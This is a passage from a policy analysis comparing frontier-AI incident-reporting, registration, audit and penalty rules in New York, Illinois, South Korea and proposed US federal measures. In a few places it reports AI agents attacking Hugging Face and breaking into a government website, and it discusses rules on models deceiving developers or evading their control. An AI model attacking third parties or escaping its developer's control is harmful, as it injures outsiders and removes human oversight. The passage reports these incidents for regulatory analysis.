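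A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. A private company that takes on a new 5% investor would probably have to file again, so a company that often raises money could file several times in two years.

DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers. California has no such list. New York's list will omit any start-up that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year. If such a company passes $500 million during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, and the act gives it no extra time to register.

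DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or to correct false information, after giving notice and holding a hearing. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to register. The state can also take other action against companies that don't register, but a spokeswoman wouldn't explain how, according to Infobae.

Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the National Law Review, the department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer that wants a different schedule needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell the state.

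DIGIT has more room to expand these duties than Cal OES does. It can consider regulations that add reporting requirements, such as making developers submit their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. That power might be broad enough to require advance notice of large training runs, though the act doesn't mention such a rule. The office is new, however, and made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review companies' frameworks.

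### What starts the 72 hours

Hochul's memo on signing the original bill described a deadline of 72 hours after a developer determined that a critical safety incident had occurred, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company could have delayed its report by taking a long time to decide whether an incident had occurred. Under the final text, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

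New York's two starting points are joined by "or", so a developer might argue that it can use the later one. That reading would make the reasonable-belief starting point almost pointless. The National Law Review advises companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief as its only starting point.

Neither state requires developers to finish investigating before they report. As in California, the initial report can be short and amended later. Seventy-two hours should be enough to write it. It may be harder to make sure that an engineer who notices something unusual outside working hours promptly tells someone who knows the law.

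### When each duty starts

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July, but the Daily Herald reported that he signed it on Monday, which was the 6th.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers file with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Some of their duties start a year later than in New York.

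| Duty | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement (large developers) | 1 January 2027, then every two years | 1 January 2027, then every year |
| Incident reports (all frontier developers) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency reports (all frontier developers) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments (large developers) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
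| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit (large developers) | Not required | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first becomes large, if later |

The later date for Illinois's framework requirement makes little difference to what the public can read in 2027, because California and New York will already require companies to publish frameworks. But Illinois's Attorney General will presumably have to wait until 2028 to sue a company for failing to follow its framework.

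The transparency report has the same contents as California's, except that large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Illinois also has whistleblower protections similar to California's, and it bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

Illinois copied its registration rules from New York so closely that it appears to have kept a drafting mistake. Both states' daily fines apply to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a statement on file, but neither act defines that term. A court would probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

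Illinois changed the definition of a frontier developer. California and New York include anyone who has begun training and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. Illinois leaves out the words about intent, so a developer could argue that it isn't covered until the run passes 10^26 operations. That argument looks weak, because Illinois still includes anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model.

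### The yearly audit in Illinois

From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that first becomes large on 1 January 2029 would have until 1 April that year to hire one.

The auditor checks the developer's framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use assessments, and whether its statements about risk are true. The audit doesn't cover the part of the act on incident reports, but the auditor could still check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

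The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor's report to include:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including the authority it gives the senior staff responsible for compliance
- the auditor's methods, the kind of information it reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

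The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor that wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the act doesn't require developers to change auditors or get the state's approval for the auditor they choose.

Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer can make them read the material on its premises and can restrict their notes. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a stolen description of a model's weaknesses could be dangerous. But tight restrictions could make it hard to check a large company's records properly.

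Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. If the developer receives the report on 1 September 2028, it has until 1 October. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it.

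An audit of this kind tests whether a company did what it promised, not whether the promises were adequate, so a company with a weak framework could get a very good report. But the audit would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project had to work from documents that OpenAI had published, whereas an auditor could have looked at internal records.

The audits could also help officials outside Illinois. If a company uses the same framework everywhere, a published finding that it departed from the framework would give the attorneys general of California and New York a reason to investigate. The company could reduce that risk by following its framework more closely or by including fewer commitments in it.

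### One incident in three states

Suppose a frontier developer discovers a critical safety incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 and already knows enough to reasonably believe it qualifies as one. The model is in use in all three states.

| State | Latest report to the state | Latest urgent disclosure, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| California | Tuesday 16 March, to Cal OES | Noon on Tuesday 2 March |
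| New York | Noon on Thursday 4 March, to DIGIT | Noon on Tuesday 2 March |
| Illinois | Noon on Thursday 4 March, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Noon on Tuesday 2 March |

The developer has to report only to the states unless someone is in imminent danger, in which case it must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's regulator states that this disclosure doesn't replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae. It is safest to read the California and Illinois laws the same way, so the developer would have to make the urgent disclosure on Tuesday and still meet each state's ordinary deadline.

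The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be after it discovers the incident. If it realises only at 6 p.m. on Wednesday that lives are at risk, the urgent disclosure is due at 6 p.m. on Thursday, six hours after the reports to New York and Illinois.

The deadlines can also move if the facts are unclear at first. Suppose the developer sees only odd gaps in its monitoring logs on Monday, and doesn't have grounds to believe the model caused them until noon on Tuesday. The report would then be due in New York and Illinois by noon on Friday. California's deadline would be 16 or 17 March, depending on whether "discovering" the incident means seeing the gaps or understanding them.

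California's 15-day deadline gives little practical benefit to a developer operating in all three states. The developer must describe the incident to New York and Illinois by Thursday, so it may as well send California the same description. If it waits, New York could still inform California first, because DIGIT may share incident reports with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulation.

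The shorter deadline doesn't make any more incidents reportable. Cal OES concluded that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. If a similar attack happened in 2027, neither state would receive a report, within 72 hours or later, unless its officials read the clause on models that deceive their developers more broadly than Cal OES did.

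All three states would also let a developer follow a designated federal standard for incident reports. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. In Illinois, following the federal standard could satisfy the whole act, but only if that standard also required comparable audits.

### Penalties, and a second New York bill

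The attorneys general of New York and Illinois can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A large developer that failed to report the same incident to all three states would risk at most $3 million if it were a first violation in each, and $7 million if it had violated all three laws before. As in California, smaller developers face no civil penalty under the New York and Illinois acts. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

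New York legislators are already considering a proposed RAISE Act 2.0 that would raise fines sharply, to up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also require yearly outside audits and quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings.

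It would also extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including well-funded start-ups with almost no revenue, which fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. The original RAISE Act also used spending to decide whom to cover, before New York adopted California's revenue test.

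## South Korea: reporting safety measures to the ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same 10^26 figure as the three US state laws, but its safety duty covers only systems that also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious, widespread risk. The operator of a covered system must manage the risks and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT (information and communication technology). When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the ministry believed that no existing model, in Korea or abroad, was covered.

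### Which systems are covered

Article 32 of the Act contains the duty but leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which the government can amend without passing a new law. The government issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act came into force, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Article 32 applies to an AI system if:

- the total compute used to train it is at least 10^26 FLOP
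- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have a widespread and serious effect on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights

*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a report for the news site ZDNet Korea, confirmed in November that a system must meet all three conditions. *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing by the trade group Business Software Alliance (BSA), lists the same conditions but later describes any AI above the compute threshold as covered, which contradicts the list and appears to be a mistake.

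In November 2025, when the decree was still a draft, The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry had considered the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 when setting its threshold, and might adjust it later. It hasn't yet done so. The government amended the decree in July 2026, but the proposal described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) dealt with matters such as public procurement and people who have difficulty using AI.

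The decree's threshold refers to the cumulative number of operations used in training. Some English-language accounts, including ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* and Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, instead describe it as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would take about 100 billion H100 chips to reach.

The other two conditions can only narrow the group of systems that pass the compute test. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2028, when the leading models are far ahead. The company could argue that the duty doesn't apply because the model doesn't use the most advanced technology. In the EU, the same model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the company would have to persuade the Commission otherwise.

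A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would also fall outside Article 32 because it is below the compute threshold. It would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate individual models below that level. The Korean decree's conditions do not allow individual designation, so the ministry would have to get the threshold lowered before Article 32 could cover the model.

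Neither the technology condition nor the risk condition has a numerical threshold. The ministry set up a support desk to help companies work out whether their systems are covered, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The Act lets a company ask the minister to formally confirm whether its AI is high-impact, which is a separate category, but it doesn't appear to offer the same procedure for Article 32.

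High-performance AI and high-impact AI have similar names but are defined differently. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) uses "high-performance AI", the ministry's label, for systems above the compute threshold. High-impact AI covers uses such as medical devices, loan assessments and recruitment, however much compute went into the model. The Stimson Center points out that a system can belong to both categories and be subject to both sets of duties. A frontier model that a hospital uses to make medical decisions might be in both.

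### Is it the model or the system?

The Act regulates systems, but developers use compute to train models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that uses one or more models. BSA points out that companies may build one language model into hundreds of systems, from translation apps to chatbots, and wants the ministry to confirm that Article 32 applies to the model.

Whether the duty applies to systems or models affects how many companies have to report. If it applies to systems, every product built on a model trained with 10^26 operations passes the compute test, and the risk condition has to separate a harmless translation app from an agent that can operate other people's computers. If it applies to models, the developer makes one assessment covering every likely use. BSA's reading fits the compute test better, but the risk condition is easier to apply to a particular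 product.

### What the operator has to do

The Act's term "AI business operator" includes companies that develop AI and companies that offer products using AI developed by others. Under Article 32, as set out in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, the operator of a covered system must:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle
- establish a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents
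- submit the results of these measures to the minister

The life cycle includes development and training, so some of this work concerns a period before the system is covered. The 56-day example run reaches 10^26 FLOP around 17 October. From then on, if the other two conditions are met, the operator has to account for risks including those from the first six weeks. A developer that started assessing these risks only in October would have to reconstruct its earlier decisions about data and training methods.

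The ministry published guidelines on these duties on the day the Act took effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*, the guidelines explain how to determine whether a system is covered and who is responsible for it, how to manage foreseeable risks, and how to handle incidents, including when to report them outside the company. They also give a procedure for submitting the results. The guidelines are a reference for compliance and are not themselves binding, and the ministry can revise them as the technology or the law changes.

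### What goes to the ministry, and when

Going by the wording of Article 32, the submission to the minister should cover which risks the operator found, how serious it thought they were, what it did about them and how it would deal with an incident. That makes the submission closer to the EU's Model Report than to its two-week notification. The Act doesn't appear to require the operator to publish any of it.

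Crossing 10^26 FLOP in a training run does not start a reporting deadline. The operator of the example model would not have to report anything to the ministry on 17 October because of the crossing, or announce the run in advance. The duty to submit results arises from the risk management work, and published accounts of the Act and decree give no date for submitting them.

BSA's filing offers some indirect evidence that there is no strict deadline for submitting safety results. The group objected in detail to the short deadlines the ministry has proposed for incident reports, but did not complain about one for safety results. A company that puts its model on sale on 1 December could therefore argue that it may finish its assessment first and file afterwards. The ministry could reply that a duty covering the whole life cycle requires results before release, or at least soon after it.

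The form of the submission is also unsettled. Article 32 requires the ministry to specify methods of compliance in a notice, a binding rule that ranks below the decree. The ministry prepared a draft notice before the Act took effect. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes that draft as part of a larger set of proposed rules. The ministry circulated another draft for comment in August 2026 but doesn't appear to have issued a final notice, so for now companies have only the guidelines to work from.

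### The draft notice on incidents and modified models

The August draft would turn the general duty to respond to incidents into a requirement to file three reports. According to BSA, an operator would have to send the ministry the first report within 24 hours of learning of a safety incident. The second, on its initial response, would be due within seven days of the first report, and the third, on how it handled the incident, within 15 days of the first report. The third report would have to cover the cause, the scale of the harm, any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

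The developer from the previous section discovers an incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. Under the draft, its first report to the ministry would be due by noon on Tuesday, two days before its reports to New York and Illinois. If it filed that report on Tuesday, its other two reports to the ministry would be due on 9 and 17 March.

BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the 24-hour deadline out of step with the EU and California. It didn't mention New York and Illinois, whose 72-hour deadline makes the Korean proposal look less unusual. BSA also wants the period to start only when the operator has confirmed that an incident is reportable. New York's legislators moved away from much the same approach when they also let the period start from a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

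BSA has a stronger case on the last report, because an operator may need more than 15 days to find the root cause of a failure in a large model. The EU's Code of Practice allows 60 days after the incident is resolved. The ministry could keep the early deadlines, so that it still learns of incidents quickly, and give operators longer to explain the cause.

The definition of an incident is also broad, covering cases in which a malfunction or similar cause actually infringes someone's life, body or fundamental rights, or seriously harms public safety. BSA notes that fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore be reportable in Korea, although California's officials said it fell outside their law. This would be true only if the system met all three conditions in the decree and the Act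 applied to a test conducted abroad.

BSA worries that operators would respond to such a broad definition by assessing fewer risks, so that fewer incidents count. Assessing fewer risks seems unlikely to have that effect, because the draft defines risk for everyone and doesn't limit incidents to those an operator had listed in advance. BSA also warns that the ministry could receive many reports of minor errors. This concern is more convincing, because the draft apparently sets no minimum level of harm to a person's rights.

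Under the draft, operators would count all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but could leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to the AI's capabilities. A company whose "substantial modification" brought an AI within Article 32 would take on the full duty.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company fine-tunes it with 1.5 × 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the second company could have to submit an assessment of the whole life cycle to the ministry, while the original developer would have to submit nothing. BSA objects that the second company can't inspect the original training data or test results. It suggests limiting that company's duties to risks from its own changes, which is similar to the EU's approach. Under the EU's one-third test, the second company probably wouldn't become a provider,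 since it used only a sixth of the original compute.

BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until a working group finishes reviewing the Act. The ministry set up the group in March 2026 with members from industry, universities and civil society. BSA takes part in the group and expects it to consider whether compute is still a suitable test. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the US technology think tank ITIF, had already called for changes to Article 32. Postponing the notice would spare companies from preparing for rules that might soon change, but Article 32 is already in force, so operators would have to keep complying without binding instructions.

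### Fines and the grace period

The minister can investigate if the ministry learns of a possible breach of Article 32 or receives a complaint about one. If the investigation finds a breach, the minister can order the operator to stop or correct it. The operator can be fined only if it ignores that order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300 at the rate The Korea Herald used), and California's maximum is almost 50 times as high.

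A $20,300 fine won't deter a company that can afford a 10^26 training run. An order to stop could matter more, especially if it interrupted a service with many Korean users, but a company that defied the order would face only the same fine. The ministry describes the arrangement as a way to encourage compliance rather than to punish.

Even this procedure is suspended for now. The ministry promised a grace period of at least one year, so the earliest it could end is 22 January 2027. The Korea Herald reports that the ministry won't conduct investigations or impose sanctions during that time and may extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI 투명성 기준 구체화…의무 이행 가이드 공개* (2026) describes the suspension more narrowly, as covering the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content and telling users about AI. That article was about guidelines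 on those rules, so it may have left out the rest. Either way, the safety duty itself has applied since January 2026.

### Representatives of foreign companies

Article 36 requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea, who acts as a point of contact for regulators. The US International Trade Administration advises American companies to check this duty if they serve Korean users without having an address or business office in the country. A company needs a representative if it meets any one of three tests, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026):

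- worldwide annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, or about $681 million
- annual sales in Korea of at least 10 billion won, or about $6.8 million
- at least one million daily users in Korea

The newspaper reported that OpenAI and Google met the criteria in January. Cho (2026) wrote in *Could you be fined for AI content?* that officials expected the requirement to affect only a few global technology companies.

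None of these tests involves training compute. A foreign company may need a representative even if Article 32 covers none of its systems. A foreign start-up with a covered system but few customers may not need one, in which case the ministry would have to deal with a company abroad. A company that fails to appoint a required representative can be fined up to 30 million won even if it hasn't ignored an order. Once the grace period ends, it could therefore be easier to fine a foreign developer for a missing representative than for a missing safety report.

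### Whether anyone has to report yet

The ministry said in January 2026 that no existing model was covered, and it doesn't appear to have published a newer statement. This claim is hard to check. Epoch AI had counted a few models above 10^26 FLOP by June 2025. The ministry may have doubted the estimates, which outsiders often have to make from incomplete information, or decided that those models didn't meet the technology or risk condition.

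The risk condition is harder to dismiss after the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, 김 reports that OpenAI told the Australian government in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website. These incidents show that advanced systems can act against third parties without permission. They don't by themselves establish a widespread threat to life or fundamental rights, but the decree requires only that a system could have such an effect.

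The public might not find out if the ministry changed its view, because the Act doesn't appear to require a list of covered systems and developers send their safety results to the minister. A company that has privately concluded that its system meets all three conditions should already be submitting those results.

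## United States: the 2026 executive order and the bills in Congress

No mandatory federal reporting requirement has replaced the one that lapsed in January 2025. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to let the government examine some models before release, but they can decline. Members of Congress and one AI company have written bills that would make federal reporting mandatory, but none had become law by early December 2026.

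| Measure | Author | Whom it covers, or would cover | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | President Trump | Developers that volunteer | In force since 2 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for those that earn and spend more | Apparently still in committee |
| AEGIS Act draft | Anthropic | Probably developers above 10^25 FLOP that also pass a revenue or spending test | Apparently not introduced |
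| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Developers above 10^26 operations | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |
| Senate leaders' draft | Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune | Unknown | Apparently not introduced |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to start again.

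### The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

The 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has no compute threshold. It applies to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies by testing their ability to carry out cyber operations. The tests are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the capability threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop the tests and design a voluntary framework for developers, a deadline the Congressional Research Service gives as 1 August 2026.

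Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

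The developer therefore gives the government access to a model rather than a report. The order doesn't call for training compute figures, plans for future runs or the results of the company's own tests, though officials could presumably request them. A developer that plans to give partners the model on 1 December could give the government access from 1 November, and the public might get it considerably later. The limit is "up to" 30 days, so a single day would also fit the wording. The order doesn't set a date for a developer that releases a model publicly without giving it to partners first.

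Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final text rules out using the section on frontier models to require a licence or approval for new models. It contains no penalty for developers that don't take part.

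A capability test can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But officials need a working model to test, so they would learn about a model later than under the 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on planned training runs. They would also test only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that a classified designation may limit transparency and lets the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model qualifies without learning why. Outsiders can't check which models should have qualified, or whether their developers took part.

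Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed a separate voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies, but argued that a single company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The June order has the same weakness, and the companies most likely to volunteer are probably not the ones that officials most need to hear from.

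### Who would report under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make reporting compulsory. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, whose rules on frontier models closely followed the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it doesn't appear to have moved since.

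The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and most of California's definitions, but sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers must recalculate these totals, which include their affiliates' revenue and spending, on the first day of each month.

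A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years would count as large under this bill, although its revenue is far below California's threshold of $500 million a year. A start-up with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, however much it spent.

| Duty | Who would owe it | When | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
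| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Commerce Department |
| Urgent disclosure | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A law enforcement agency |
| Summary of risk assessments from internal use | Large and very large | Every three months, or on another schedule the department accepts | Commerce Department |
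| Frontier AI framework | Large and very large | One year after enactment, or 90 days after becoming large, if later | The public |
| Registration | Large and very large | Same start date, then yearly | Commerce Department, which publishes a list |
| Audit of compliance with the framework | Large and very large | Same start date for hiring an auditor, then yearly | The public and officials, in redacted form |
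| Assessment by a licensed evaluator | Very large | At least every six months | Commerce Department and the developer |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme. The requirements for transparency reports and both kinds of incident report would apply to any developer above 10^26 operations, regardless of its revenue or spending. A developer that missed a report could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A small frontier developer that reported an incident ten days late could therefore be fined up to $10 million, whereas it would face no civil penalty under the three state laws.

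The bill lists assessments of catastrophic risk, made under the developer's framework, among the contents of a transparency report. Only large developers need a framework, so smaller ones could apparently omit the assessments. A developer that redacts a report would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which Californian officials don't get. If a developer deploys a model confidentially for security reasons, it could send the report to the department and delay publication. That might suit a company giving a model to trusted partners under Trump's order.

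The bill also covers more incidents than state laws do. Unauthorised access to model weights would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, and so would loss of control of a frontier model. California officials decided that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below their threshold. Under this bill it would very probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that phrase and a company could dispute that.

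The bill would not require developers to give notice of a training run. The registration statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and transparency reports don't have to include training compute. The department would learn of a small developer's model when the company released it or reported an incident. It might learn of a large developer's model a little earlier, through the quarterly summaries. The bill would therefore restore a federal duty to report, but not the early warning that the Commerce Department's quarterly reports were meant to provide.

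The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, but if those improvements made dangerous capabilities possible with well under 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the compute threshold.

### Licensed evaluators and emergency orders

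Under the bill, very large developers would have an outside evaluator as well as an auditor. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The evaluator, licensed by the Under Secretary, would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Its reports would go to the department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften a finding before officials saw it.

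A developer that receives one of these reports on 1 March has until 15 March to tell the evaluator how it will fix any problems. The evaluator then has seven days, until 22 March at the latest, to give an opinion on whether those fixes are adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the department its own follow-up report, with the main findings and the evaluator's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the evaluator's report. If the evaluator later learns something that undermines its conclusions, it must send a supplementary report within seven days.

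The bill sets a rather loose standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic, and the bill doesn't explain how. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow the range of conclusions evaluators reach.

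An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing and then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

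### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

Anthropic has drafted a rival bill. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company was showing the draft to lawmakers, and Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it as an early, private draft, so its exact wording isn't public.

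Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Published accounts give no deadline for those incident reports, and the 72-hour deadline they mention applies to outside evaluators. These evaluators would register with the department and periodically review each company and its models. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

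Under Anthropic's proposed bill, an evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would start the 72 hours when the evaluator reaches its conclusion. An evaluator that saw clear danger in the second week of a two-month review would have to report it within 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, but might be able to wait until the end of the review under Anthropic's bill.

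The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The department would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Anthropic has a direct interest in that limit because, according to CNA, the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only federal way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary could issue one without going to a judge first.

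Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who defended the legality of the 2024 reporting proposal, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable." He said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. His assessment looks right on the points that are public, at least for emergencies.

### Would 10^25 FLOP reach small companies?

Sacks attacked the draft the day after it became public, objecting to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the leading models use around 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times as much. Rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect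 established developers from competition, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported.

He is right that a start-up can now afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. With the H100 chips and 50% utilisation used in earlier examples, a run of that size takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $11 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

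But Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the June document on which the draft is based, covers only developers that pass the compute threshold and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats the condition. A start-up that had spent $11 million on a training run would be far below both figures.

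In the framework, the money test applies to all the proposed obligations. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that the draft keeps the test. Press accounts of the draft don't confirm that the test applies to every obligation, but if it does, Sacks's objection fails for small companies as they are today.

It still has some force for larger companies. A company that earns $600 million from AI products and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered, even though the leading models use 50 times as much compute. More companies will fit that description as the AI business grows, especially if Congress leaves the dollar figures fixed. Raising the compute threshold would exempt them, but it would risk missing efficient models, as in the EU.

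His complaint arguably fits the FRONTIER Act better, because a developer with no revenue would still have to produce transparency and incident reports. But that bill's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and under the same assumptions, a training run of that size would alone cost about $112 million. A company that can spend that much can probably afford to publish a short report and tell the government when it loses control of a model.

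### What would happen to the state laws

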